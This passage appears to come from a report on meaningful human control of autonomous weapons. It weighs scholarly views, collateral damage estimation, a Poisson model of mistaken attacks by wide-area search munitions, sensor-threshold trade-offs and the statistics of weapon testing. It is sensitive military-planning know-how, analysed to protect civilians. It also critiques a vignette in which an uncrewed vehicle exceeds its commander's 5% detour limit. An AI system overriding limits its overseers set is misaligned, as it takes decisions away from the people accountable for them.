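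But we can predict this because chess programs have played many games with clear results. Hua's own model is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and became far better than any human. In Go, both players see the whole board and every game has a winner. After an airstrike, investigators may struggle to establish how many civilians died, let alone how many would have died if the weapon had chosen another target. Without that evidence, an armed force can't tell whether a surprising choice is brilliant or wrong. Hua gives a good reason not to assume that more human control is always safer, but that doesn't justify removing the supervisor from any particular weapon.

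Wood would not accept the weapons Hua has in mind. Wood's argument assumes that people fix the program before launch, so he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. A weapon that is valuable because it makes choices its users would have rejected can hardly be an extension of their will.

### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the term "control" with "command". They borrow from "mission command", in which a commander explains the purpose of a mission and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. They think constant supervision defeats the purpose of autonomy and gives the enemy a communications link to attack.

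Hepworth and colleagues use a rescue, not an attack, as their example. A commander orders an uncrewed vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital under cover, and to report back if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message that doesn't get through, then takes the detour anyway. The commander finds out partway through and approves. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success because the vehicle served the commander's overall intent.

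On an hour's journey, 7% is about four minutes. The same freedom would be much more dangerous in a weapon. If a munition may search a square 5 kilometres on each side, and it enlarges that area by 7% to follow a target, it covers another 1.75 square kilometres, which might include a village that the commander had deliberately left out. Wood treats the limits themselves as the control, so a weapon that may relax them when it loses contact is no longer under control in his sense. Hepworth and colleagues do want machines to act within certified bounds, and an armed force could make some limits absolute. But their example shows how easily a machine following "intent" can override a number that the commander chose for a reason.

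Another weakness of the comparison with a subordinate is that soldiers, unlike weapons, can answer for what they do. Miller, a US Army lawyer, defines meaningful human control in *Command Responsibility* (2021) as the control that responsible command requires. Under this definition, commanders must be able to understand the weapon, limit at least the time and space in which it operates, and investigate if it does something unexpected. Miller points out that commanders are already liable for their forces' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act.

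When a soldier shoots a prisoner, however, a court can try the soldier as well as the commander. Nobody can punish a weapon, and it can't question an order or refuse a clearly unlawful one, as a soldier can. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines, although they think a commander's confidence in the machine may be enough.

Wood largely avoids this problem because he treats the weapon as a tool, like a grenade, and nobody holds a tool accountable. But if the weapon is a tool, the commander shouldn't give it the freedom that armies give soldiers. Armies can allow soldiers that freedom partly because soldiers have to account for how they use it.

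### What the user cannot judge in advance

Before launch, the user approves a description of targets without judging the particular object the weapon will attack. A soldier who wants to destroy every tank in a grid square probably doesn't want to destroy one whose crew is waving a white flag, or a wreck that children are playing on, though both may fit the description. Wood can reply that the soldier accepted this risk beforehand. But accepting the risk is different from judging whether to attack a particular target, and the law forbids attacking people who have surrendered, even if such cases are rare.

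A better profile would help only partly, because an object's legal status often depends on what people are using it for. A civilian lorry can become a lawful target while it carries shells to a gun battery. A military ambulance normally remains protected, even if it has the same chassis as a troop carrier. Sensors can measure weight, heat and noise, but these don't reveal the purpose of a journey. A list of protected markings would help the weapon recognise the ambulance, as long as mud or darkness doesn't hide the red cross.

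A strike can also become disproportionate after launch, even if nothing near the target changes. Suppose a commander launches a munition to destroy a radar before an air raid at six in the morning, and accepts that the strike may kill two civilians who work nearby. At half past five, headquarters tells the commander that the raid is cancelled, but the commander has no way to send the munition new instructions. The radar and the two civilians are where the commander expected, but destroying the radar now achieves much less, so the same harm may have become excessive.

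A shorter search would reduce this problem, though the munition needs some time to find anything. Wood could also point out that the law requires only feasible precautions, and it isn't feasible to recall a weapon that has no radio. But the commander chose that weapon, and Miller explains that if several weapons would achieve the same advantage, attackers must use the one that puts civilians at least risk. If a munition with a working link was available and would have achieved the same advantage, the commander should probably have used it.

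McFarland, who shares much of Wood's view of control, accepts that meeting these duties may require "significant levels of direct human involvement" in some cases.

### How far is an autonomous weapon like a shell?

Wood replies that ordinary weapons raise the same difficulties. If control had to be exercised in real time, he argues, planting anti-tank mines or firing long-range artillery would be inherently wrong. A gunner can't recall a shell either, or be certain that nobody has walked into its path.

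We can test the comparison by starting with a gunner who fires a shell at one known tank, then changing one factor at a time. The shell flies for 40 seconds and lands within 50 metres of the aim point, and there are no civilians nearby. All the figures in this comparison are illustrative.

If the flight takes 30 minutes instead, many more people could arrive after launch. Someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers about 55 metres in 40 seconds, but 2.5 kilometres in half an hour. The comparison still holds fairly well for a fixed building, because planners can study who comes and goes. According to Cummings, teams of analysts often spend days or weeks preparing such missions. The comparison holds less well for a tank, which may have driven away before the weapon arrives.

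Suppose the time is 40 seconds again, but the munition can select any tank within one square kilometre, an area about 127 times that of the 50-metre circle. If there is one tractor per 10 square kilometres that the sensors would mistake for a tank, the chance of finding such a tractor is less than 1 in 1,000 in the circle and about 1 in 10 in the square kilometre.

Autonomous weapons also err differently from artillery. Shells scatter around a point that the gunner chose, so people are safer the farther they are from that point. If a munition attacks whatever fits its target profile, a tractor that fits the profile is no safer 600 metres from the nearest tank than beside it. Grenade fragments don't seek out things that resemble the enemy, which weakens Wood's comparison between their scatter and the uncertainty of autonomous weapons.

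Allowing more types of target makes little difference by itself. If the gunner may hit any military vehicle in the 50-metre circle, they can still find out which vehicles are there. Over a square kilometre, the commander would have to judge tanks, supply lorries and field ambulances in advance, and decide how much harm to civilians each target would justify.

The presence of civilians doesn't by itself invalidate the comparison either. If a family lives 40 metres from the tank, the gunner can weigh the danger to them against the value of destroying the tank, and decide not to fire. But a commander who releases a searching munition over a square kilometre with 20 houses and five military vehicles doesn't know which of the 100 possible pairings of a house and a vehicle will matter. Over an empty stretch of sea, by contrast, a long flight and a wide search would add little risk to civilians.

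So the comparison is sound for a weapon that attacks a known object, even after a fairly long flight, if the object does not move. It is weaker when the weapon searches an area too large for the commander to know what is there, and the problem is much worse if the area contains many kinds of objects and civilians. Of Wood's examples, the anti-tank mine is the most similar to a searching weapon, because it also waits for a vehicle that nobody has picked out. But states have a special protocol for mines, so the example is poor evidence that searching weapons need no special rules.

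### Foreseeing what the limits allow

Wood's argument depends on his own condition that users know a system well enough to "reasonably foresee the outcomes it will bring about" and know how to narrow those outcomes.

He doesn't apply this consistently. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is merely using it negligently, and that people control even unpredictable weapons. If so, the standard counts almost any weapon that works as under meaningful control. The condition is more useful if it means that users must foresee what the limits allow, though not exactly what will happen. Someone who throws a grenade can meet it, because they know roughly how far the fragments will fly.

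For an autonomous weapon, this means the user should be able to say before launch what could match the profile in that area during those hours. For each kind of object, the user must either judge that an attack would be lawful or have good reason to think the object won't be there. The law already requires combatants to gather information about the place, the target and the weapon's effects, as the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway?* points out. How well anyone can estimate what could match the profile, and whether the weapon will keep to its limits, are separate problems.

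Wood's suggestion of using the anti-tank weapon at night shows how much local knowledge a user may need to set such limits. During harvest, farmers may drive combines well after dark. A user unaware of this may limit the weapon to night use in good conscience, and it may then attack a combine. Knowing about the harvest, the user could instead wait a few weeks or require the weapon's camera to confirm each target.

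Wood assumes that users act in good faith. But even a conscientious commander has a reason to choose a larger search area, because it is likely to contain more tanks. An armed force could counter this by asking the commander to write down, before releasing the weapon, everything that might trigger an attack. If the list includes things the commander can't judge, the limits should be tighter. If tighter limits would leave the weapon with nothing to find, the commander needs a different weapon, or a person who can still call off the attack.

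## How can the effects of an attack be predicted when nobody can intervene?

A commander who has listed everything that might trigger a weapon must still estimate how many of those things it will attack. If the list contains tanks, combines and timber lorries, the commander needs to know roughly how many of each are in the area, and how often the weapon mistakes a combine or a lorry for a tank. The commander can then estimate the harm with simple arithmetic. The estimate helps in deciding where to release the weapon, but it covers only part of what people mean by a predictable weapon.

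### Predictable, reliable and understandable

Reliability is how consistently a weapon works as intended. If one munition in ten fails to explode, the weapon isn't very reliable, but a commander who knows the failure rate can allow for it by sending two.

Predictability is the extent to which people can know what a weapon will do in given circumstances, and with what effects. The ICRC distinguishes a narrow sense, knowing the process by which a weapon works, from a broad sense, knowing the outcome. An anti-personnel mine may explode every time a certain weight presses on it, which makes it reliable and predictable in the narrow sense, but it is highly unpredictable in the broad sense because nobody knows who will step on it or when. The ICRC makes the same point about loitering munitions that search for radars.

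A weapon is understandable if people can make sense of why it behaves as it does. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats this as a requirement for artificial intelligence, separate from the requirement that it do what people expect. A weapon can meet one requirement without the other. Anyone can understand a mine, but they can't predict whom it will kill. After thousands of trials, a crew may predict quite well how often recognition software will recognise a tank, although nobody can explain how it does so.

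Understanding the weapon matters most when the battlefield differs from the trials, because past results are then a poor guide and somebody has to work out what the differences will change. It also matters after an attack. Investigators need to know why the weapon behaved as it did and whether its users reasonably anticipated the effects, according to *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), which summarises the institute's research, including the 2020 report.

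They also say that predictability and understandability depend on the surroundings and on how well the particular users understand the system, so neither can be measured once and for all. *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI* says Holland Michel recommends developing standardised metrics to grade both qualities, but a grade would mean little without a description of the surroundings and users it applied to.

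*Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) questions what predictability requires and argues that focusing on it is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes. This is partly right, since a weapon that destroys everything moving in a village is very predictable, but predictability allows people to decide against using such a weapon there. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* describes predictability and reliability as ways of connecting human intent to the eventual consequences of an attack.

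*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that predictability should take priority over performance. Suppose one weapon attacks 1% of the civilian lorries it meets, wherever it is. Another attacks 0.5% on average, but the rate varies between 0.1% and 5% from place to place, and nobody knows why. A planner could probably do less harm with the first weapon, despite its higher average, because they would know to keep it away from busy roads but wouldn't know which roads to avoid with the second.

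### Which object, or how many?

An insurer can predict fairly well how many houses in a large city will burn down next year, but not which ones. The user of an autonomous weapon may likewise have a good estimate of how many wrong engagements to expect, but not know which vehicles the weapon will hit.

Spazian and colleagues call a related problem the "known unknowns" paradox. It may be impossible to hold people responsible for harm from a technical fault that nobody could specifically anticipate. Yet all autonomous systems fail, so people can anticipate harm without knowing when or how it will happen. Like the responsibility gap, the paradox is less troubling when somebody has estimated the risk before launch.

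The law requires both kinds of prediction. Under the rule of proportionality, attackers must estimate how much harm to expect. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) points out that they must also do "everything feasible" to verify that their targets are not protected. Verification is about a particular object, so an attacker can't use a statistic about lorries in general to verify that the vehicle in front of the weapon is a tank.

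### How planners estimate the effects of a bomb

When an air force attacks a building with an ordinary bomb, planners have already chosen the target, so they mainly need to estimate where the bomb will land and how far its effects will reach.

They often express accuracy as the radius around the aim point within which half of the bombs land. If the misses scatter evenly in all directions in the usual bell-shaped pattern, about 94% of bombs land within twice that radius and 99.8% within three times. So if half land within 10 metres, nearly all land within 30. (The figures in this example, and in the ones below, are illustrative unless a source is named.)

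Washburn's *Notes on Firing Theory* describes a weapon's reach with a "damage function", which gives the chance that the weapon kills a target at a given distance. Adding up this chance over all the surrounding ground gives the weapon's "lethal area". A bomb that kills everyone within 20 metres and half of the people between 20 and 40 metres away has a lethal area of about 3,100 square metres. If people are spread evenly at 1,000 per square kilometre, the bomb will kill about three of them on average.

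People are not spread evenly, so armed forces examine what is around the target, a process they call collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) sets out the US policy, along with the rules for managing places that forces must not strike. A later version (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015) includes five basic questions. In outline, planners ask whether they have identified the target, whether civilians or protected objects are within the weapon's reach, and whether another weapon or method would spare them. If no alternative would, they estimate how many civilians the attack would hurt and ask whether this would be excessive, or whether a more senior commander must decide.

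Planners do much of this work by consulting tables and filling in worksheets. According to a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026), trainees use reference tables of "collateral effects radii", a worksheet for analysing aim points and another for estimating casualties. The radius is the distance from the aim point at which a weapon might still harm civilians or their property. Planners draw a circle of that radius on the map and check what is inside it. They may then choose a smaller bomb to shrink the circle, or wait until an office inside it has closed. CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, stresses that its method is a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework". Someone still has to weigh the estimated risk against the military advantage.

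It is unclear how accurate these estimates are. The trade newspaper Defense Daily reported that the United States apparently did not check its estimates of civilian casualties against casualty numbers after strikes. Lewis, an analyst, told the paper that such statistics were practical and necessary, because predicted and actual harm differed. Defense Daily also reported that the Pentagon maintained its process was rigorous and said it routinely updated the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. Lewis has the better argument, since people can follow a rigorous method and still get estimates that are consistently too low. Checking might also show that some estimates are too high, which would give commanders more freedom to act.

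### What a searching weapon adds

Planners can't draw that circle for a weapon that selects its target after launch. They also can't fully answer whether they have identified the target, and the later questions depend on that answer.

This matters less for a fixed defensive weapon. *Increasing complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that guns such as the Goalkeeper and the Phalanx stay in one position, so the user understands the surroundings and knows roughly where the weapon will apply force. The user of a munition that searches a valley lacks this knowledge.

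An autonomous weapon may harm civilians by mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one, or by correctly attacking a military vehicle with civilians nearby. Existing methods can help planners estimate the harm to bystanders if they know what kinds of places the military vehicles are likely to be in. But planners also need to estimate how many civilian vehicles the weapon will attack by mistake.

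### A simple model of mistaken attacks

Researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology worked on this about two decades ago, mainly to find out whether munitions that search a wide area would destroy enough targets. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, starts with "false targets", objects similar enough in size or shape to fool the recognition software. He multiplies their number per square kilometre by the chance that the munition attacks one when it meets it. The result is the rate of false attacks per square kilometre searched. Multiplying by the area gives the number to expect:

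expected wrong engagements = area × civilian objects per square kilometre × chance that each is attacked

Suppose a group of munitions searches for military vehicles across 10 square kilometres, with 0.2 military vehicles and 30 civilian vehicles per square kilometre. The munitions have a 0.9 chance of attacking each military vehicle and a 0.005 chance of attacking each civilian one. On average, they should attack 10 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.8 military vehicles and 10 × 30 × 0.005 = 1.5 civilian vehicles.

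To find the chance of at least one wrong engagement, it is easiest to start with the chance of none. Each of the 300 civilian vehicles has a 99.5% chance of being left alone. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 300 escape is 0.995 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 22%. When there are many vehicles and each is at small risk, this is almost the same as e (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus the expected number. So:

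chance of at least one wrong engagement = 1 − e^(−expected wrong engagements)

If 1.5 wrong engagements are expected, the chance of at least one is 78%, and the chance of three or more, at least twice the expected number, is 19%. The Poisson formula used here is exact if the vehicles are scattered at random, so that their number varies around 300.

The software in this example ignores 99.5% of civilian vehicles, but about 45% of the attacks (1.5 out of 3.3) are still wrong because there are 150 civilian vehicles for every military one. The table shows what happens if the commander changes the plan but keeps the same munitions.

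| Plan | Right engagements expected | Wrong engagements expected | Chance of at least one wrong | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sq km, 30 civilian vehicles per sq km | 1.8 | 1.5 | 78% | 45% |
| Half the area, same traffic | 0.9 | 0.75 | 53% | 45% |
| 10 sq km, 3 civilian vehicles per sq km | 1.8 | 0.15 | 14% | 8% |
| 1 sq km where scouts have located the same military vehicles, 30 civilian vehicles per sq km | 1.8 | 0.15 | 14% | 8% |

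Halving the area halves both the harm and the number of military vehicles the munitions destroy, so if the harm in the original plan was excessive compared with the advantage, it will probably still be excessive in the smaller one. The commander would do better to find somewhere with less traffic. Better scouting works equally well in this example, because it lets the commander leave out nine square kilometres that contain civilian vehicles but no military ones.

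So the software's error rate alone is of little use in predicting how a weapon will perform. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly concludes that reliability assessments should guide a weapon's use in a particular context and are less likely to justify a blanket verdict on it. NSCAI, a US commission on artificial intelligence and national security, applied the same reasoning to supervision, suggesting that a weapon operating for a long time in a city may need more frequent human authorisation than a similar one underwater or in space.

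Planners could also decide how many wrong engagements they will accept, then use the formula to calculate the largest area the munitions may search. With a limit of 0.1 wrong engagements, that area would be only about two-thirds of a square kilometre in the busy valley, but almost 7 square kilometres in the quiet one. US forces used to have a comparable figure for ordinary strikes, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, but removed it from their doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that such values make people discuss what harm is acceptable. A limit on wrong engagements might prompt the same discussion, although commanders could come to treat it as an allowance.

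### How the weapon compares with a bomb

The formula for wrong engagements resembles the calculation for a bomb. Washburn observes that lethal area plays a role similar to "sweep width" in search theory, the width of the strip a searcher effectively covers. The munitions in the example search 10 square kilometres and attack 0.5% of the civilian vehicles there. On average, this does as much damage to civilian vehicles as a bomb that destroys every one within 126 metres of a random point in the valley, an area of 0.05 square kilometres.

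A commander might well accept a bomb with that radius on open ground. Although the averages are equal, people can do much more to reduce the harm from the bomb than from searching munitions. Planners can move the bomb's aim point if too many vehicles are around it, but searching munitions have no aim point to move.

### What if the assumptions are wrong?

The calculation assumes that the group has enough munitions to attack everything it identifies as a target. Jacques was interested in a munition that destroys itself in its first attack, so its search ends as soon as it attacks anything. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) gives a formula for this case. With the figures for the busy valley, one munition has a 53% chance of hitting a military vehicle first, a 44% chance of hitting a civilian one first, and a 4%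 chance of finding nothing to attack.

A single warhead therefore limits the damage to one wrong engagement, but it does not limit the share of attacks that are wrong. It also makes a smaller search area less useful. With one warhead, halving the area reduces the chance of a wrong engagement only from 44% to 37%, because the munition will probably find something to attack in half the area anyway.

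The model also assumes that planners know how many civilian vehicles are in the area. In Jacques's example, a munition searching for a Scud missile launcher in the desert would make far fewer false attacks than one searching for a command van around a motorway junction. Traffic changes with the time of day, and an evacuation can fill an empty road.

Suppose the commander thinks that 3 and 30 vehicles per square kilometre are equally likely. The chance of three or more wrong engagements is then nearly 10%, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the valley is busy. Putting the average of 16.5 vehicles into the formula gives the correct expected number of wrong engagements, 0.83, but a chance of only about 5% for three or more. So a planner who uses a single best guess will tend to underestimate the risk of the worst outcomes. It would be better to calculate both cases, though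 counting the vehicles would be better than either method.

It also helps to know what kinds of vehicle are in the valley. Jacques recommends distinguishing several types of false target, partly so that planners can estimate the damage to civilian vehicles. Of the 30 vehicles per square kilometre, perhaps 28 are cars, each with a 0.001 chance of being attacked, and 2 are lorries, each with a 0.061 chance. The expected number of wrong engagements over the valley is still 1.5, but the commander now knows that lorries account for most of it. Releasing the weapon on a Sunday, when the lorries are off the road, reduces the expected number to 0.28.

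If errors are not independent, the risk can change greatly while the average number of errors stays the same. Suppose the weapon is right about everything except one model of lorry, which it always attacks, and there is a 7.5% chance that a convoy of 20 such lorries will be in the valley. The expected number of wrong engagements is again 1.5, but there is a 92.5% chance of none and a 7.5% chance of 20, provided there are enough munitions. Errors that occur together are a particular danger when many weapons use the same software. A second munition that follows the first along the same path is also not an independent check because, as Jacques points out, it meets the same false targets in the same places.

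Finally, the model's predictions hold only if the error rate stays the same. If the chance of attacking a civilian vehicle were 0.02 on the day of the attack instead of 0.005, the munitions would make 6 wrong attacks on average, or 77% of all their attacks. Measuring such rates and explaining why they shift in the field is a large problem of its own.

### Choosing an error rate

People partly choose the error rate when they set how closely an object must resemble a target before the weapon attacks. Lowering this threshold makes the weapon miss fewer tanks but attack more lorries.

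Kish and colleagues calculated this trade-off for one munition looking for a single target among, on average, 25 false ones. With the constant threshold that gives the best chance of attacking the target, the munition attacks it in 53.5% of searches and attacks a false target in 31.8%. If the planner allows a false attack in at most 20% of searches, the munition attacks the real target in 48.3%. This limit prevents more than a third of the false attacks, but also about a tenth of the correct ones. Many commanders would accept this exchange, and the law on precautions may require them to.

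Kish and colleagues also let the threshold vary during the flight, and found that this improved the chance of hitting the target by at most 3.4% over the best constant threshold. Without a limit on false attacks, the best strategy was to become less selective as the search went on. By the end the munition attacked anything it met, because no time was left to find a better target. They call this "go for broke". With a tight limit on false attacks, the best threshold was nearly constant.

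Although these calculations describe an imaginary munition and don't show that anyone has built a weapon that behaves like this, they show why a commander should ask what the designers were trying to maximise. A munition that is very selective for its first 20 minutes and indiscriminate for its last five could have an acceptable average error rate and still be especially dangerous to people living at the far end of its route. Kish and colleagues thought a low rate of false attacks was crucial if soldiers were to accept autonomous operation.

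### Why an average doesn't make an attack lawful

A commander could combine the estimates to predict the average outcome of an attack in the busy valley. If each wrong engagement kills two civilians on average, and each correct one kills 0.2 bystanders, the attack can be expected to kill about 3.4 civilians and destroy 1.8 military vehicles. The commander could then judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

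This treats the whole release as one attack. If each engagement counts as a separate attack, as it might when the engagements are far apart, someone has to judge each one, and the total is of little use. An average can mislead even when the weapon will strike only once.

Suppose a munition will strike one of ten tanks, all equally likely. Nine are on open ground, and the tenth is beside a bus with 20 passengers, who would all die if that tank were hit. The expected harm is two civilian deaths, which a commander might accept for an important tank. But they might well consider 20 deaths excessive, and would hold fire if they could see the bus. The average makes the launch look acceptable because it spreads the deaths at the tenth tank over all ten.

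Commanders always act on incomplete information, and the law judges them by what they could reasonably have known. If nobody could have learned about the bus, the average may be the best guide available. In this example, however, the commander knows before launch that one of the ten places is different, so they could exclude the area around the bus and give up only a tenth of their chances. A commander who uses the average instead ignores information that would have saved the passengers.

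Averages are even less help with the rule of distinction, because destroying enough tanks elsewhere can't make up for an attack on civilians. Honest mistakes are not automatically unlawful, but a soldier who fires at a lorry by mistake has usually looked at that lorry and thought it was a military vehicle. With the munitions, the software's comparison is the only check on the particular vehicle, and in the busy valley the commander knows beforehand that it will be wrong in 45% of attacks. It is hard to see how that could count as doing everything feasible to verify the targets. In the quiet valley, where the figure is 8%, people could reasonably disagree, and the law doesn't specify an acceptable error rate.

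*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits when, where and how people may use autonomous weapons, but can't justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. The comparison between the two valleys supports this, at least for weapons that attack vehicles. A manufacturer's error rate can't establish that a weapon is lawful to use, because the same munitions attack the wrong targets ten times as often in one valley as in the other.

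The result of one attack doesn't show whether the estimate was good. Even if every figure is correct, about one release in seven will hit a civilian vehicle in the quiet valley, and more than one in five will hit none in the busy valley. An investigator would need to know what figures the commander had before launch, where they came from, and whether anyone could have obtained better ones in the time available.

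## How much can testing prove?

A commander needs to know a weapon's error rate to predict mistaken attacks, and most evidence for that rate comes from trials. Testers might fly a munition without a warhead over a range and record whether it tries to attack any of the civilian vehicles there. If it passes 600 vehicles and tries to attack none, its error rate is probably low, though not necessarily zero. How low a rate testers can infer depends on the number of trials and how closely they resemble the battlefield.

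### How many clean trials are enough?

Let p be the chance that the munition attacks a civilian vehicle it meets. If the trials are independent, the chance that it leaves all n vehicles alone is (1 − p)^n, as in the valley example. Statisticians ask how large p could be before a clean record became surprising, and they often treat a chance below 5% as surprising. The borderline value of p satisfies:

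(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. With 600 clean trials it is 0.005, the rate that produced 1.5 wrong engagements among 300 civilian vehicles in the busy valley. It takes 3,000 clean trials to support a rate below 0.001, and 30,000 to support one below 0.0001. If a commander would accept only 0.1 expected wrong engagements among those 300 vehicles, testers would need about 9,000 clean trials. (The trial figures in this section are illustrative unless a source is named.)

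The bound means that a munition with a true error rate of 0.005 would get through 600 trials without an error only about one time in 20. The chance that this particular munition has a rate below 0.005 isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on the error rates typical of such munitions.

If the munition attacks one vehicle during the trials, the calculation must include the chance of exactly one failure as well as the chance of none. The upper bound on p is then the value that satisfies e^(−np) × (1 + np) = 0.05, which is about 4.74/n. With 600 trials, one failure raises the bound from 0.005 to 0.0079, and testers would need about 950 trials in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 0.005.

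| Failures in 600 trials | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Total trials needed to support 0.005 with that many failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0050 | 600 |
| 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0079 | 950 |
| 2 | 0.0033 | 0.0105 | 1,260 |
| 5 | 0.0083 | 0.0175 | 2,100 |

The US Department of Defense normally uses 80% confidence, according to *Reliability Test Planning for Mean Time Between Failures Best Practice* (Kensler, 2014), a guide for military testers. At that level, one failure in n trials gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. A munition that attacked one vehicle in 600 would therefore meet a required maximum failure rate of 0.005 at 80% confidence but not at 95%. At 80% confidence, a munition whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 20% chance of passing.

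Strict tests also reject good weapons. A munition with a true failure rate of 0.001, a fifth of the maximum allowed, has only a 55% chance of completing 600 trials without a failure. Kensler therefore recommends longer tests that allow more failures. In her example, a drone must average at least 100 hours between failures. A 300-hour test that allows one failure would pass a drone averaging 200 hours only 56% of the time, while a 908-hour test that allows six failures would pass it about 83% of the time. The two tests are equally likely to reject a drone that falls just short of the requirement.

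A programme that can't afford the longer test may be tempted to repeat the short one until the weapon passes. If a munition with a true failure rate of exactly 0.005 goes through the 600-trial test ten times, it has a 40% chance of completing at least one run without a failure. A clean run is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many runs came before it.

### Trials that don't resemble the battlefield

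The formula assumes independent trials, but 600 passes over the same 20 parked lorries are not independent. If the software recognises a given lorry either from every angle or from none, the testers have learned about only 20 vehicles, and the upper bound is about 14% rather than 0.5%.

An overall rate can also hide a weakness with one kind of vehicle. If 30 of the 600 vehicles were ambulances and the munition attacked none of them, the bound for ambulances alone is nearly 10%. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that nobody has yet observed, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the 3/n rule can also give an upper limit for a subgroup, such as one age group. Adding up the bounds for ten kinds of vehicle would probably overstate the total risk, because all ten rates are unlikely to be as high as their bounds. *Estimating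 Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about combining pessimistic estimates in this way.

Even independent trials measure performance only in conditions like those on the range. Suppose the munition attacks 0.1% of civilian vehicles in clear weather and 5% in fog, and 12 of its 600 trials took place in fog. It has a 30% chance of making no wrong attacks in the trials, and that result would appear to support an error rate below 0.5%. In a week of fog, its real rate would be ten times that, or 15 wrong attacks among 300 civilian vehicles.

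Weather is relatively easy to plan for because testers know that fog occurs and can wait for it. It's harder to anticipate how a new place will differ. Farmers there may drive machinery that is new to the software, or carry loads that change a lorry's outline. The sensors may differ too, if a factory switches to a cheaper camera or the lens gets dirty. Civilians may change their behaviour because of the weapon, for instance by driving at night without lights or travelling in groups.

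War also puts familiar objects in unfamiliar positions. In her article for Technology and Society, Cummings reproduced a test in which recognition software misidentified a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in simulated images that showed them in unusual poses, such as a bus on its side. Drivers rarely see such poses, but she pointed out that they are typical of a battlefield. The example dates from 2019, so it doesn't show how often current software would fail. But a test set containing only upright vehicles would miss this weakness, however many pictures it had.

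Cummings also wrote that engineers didn't know how to predict when such software would make a mistake. This makes it hard to choose which trials to run. Engineers can work out which loads are most dangerous to a bridge and test those, but they may not know whether fog, shadows or an unusual paint colour affects recognition software most. They therefore have to test a wide range of conditions and hope it includes the important ones.

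### An enemy who looks for the failures

A low failure rate in random trials is weak evidence of how a weapon will perform against an enemy who is trying to make it fail. Suppose the munition has a weakness that shows up in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary situations. Six hundred random trials would miss it about 94% of the time. This might not matter much if the situation stayed rare, but an enemy who discovers the weakness can create that situation every day.

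The enemy's countermeasures can also endanger civilians indirectly. Decoys may draw munitions towards a village. If the enemy disguises its lorries as civilian ones, the munition may stop attacking them, and the munition's users may respond by loosening the target profile. The munition would then attack more real civilian lorries than it did in the trials, which used the stricter profile.

Armed forces can ask a team of their own to play the enemy. This finds weaknesses much better than random testing does, but it doesn't produce an error rate. If the team finds nothing in two weeks, we know only that those people couldn't defeat the weapon in that time. An enemy may capture several munitions and study them for months. The results also go out of date as the enemy learns, so the team needs to repeat its work during a war.

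### Failure rates too low to test

People want the most serious failures to be extremely rare. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines software for tasks such as controlling an aircraft, where the required chance of failure during a ten-hour mission may be one in a billion. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before it failed. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still expect to wait 114 years.

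One of two possible ways around this is to fix each fault as it appears, measure how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required rate. But the last fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

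The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But people working separately can make the same mistakes on the same hard cases. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

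This second argument applies to weapons that require two sensors to agree. If a camera and a heat sensor each mistake 1% of civilian lorries for tanks, independent errors would give a combined rate of 1 in 10,000. But if half of the lorries that fool the camera also fool the heat sensor, the combined rate is 1 in 200. To support the lower figure, testers would need to run about 30,000 trials of the two sensors together without both being fooled, and testing each sensor separately wouldn't be enough.

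Butler and Finelli accept that testing can measure low and moderate reliability, and ordinary trials could establish a wrong-engagement rate of 0.005 or 0.001 per vehicle. Ashmore, of Britain's defence laboratory, also argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli's impossibility result matters more for very rare and very serious failures, such as a munition flying out of its area and attacking a town. It also matters when munitions are used in very large numbers. If an army releases 100,000 munitions and each meets 100 civilian vehicles, even a rate of one in a million means about ten wrong engagements, and supporting that rate would take 3 million trials without a wrong engagement.

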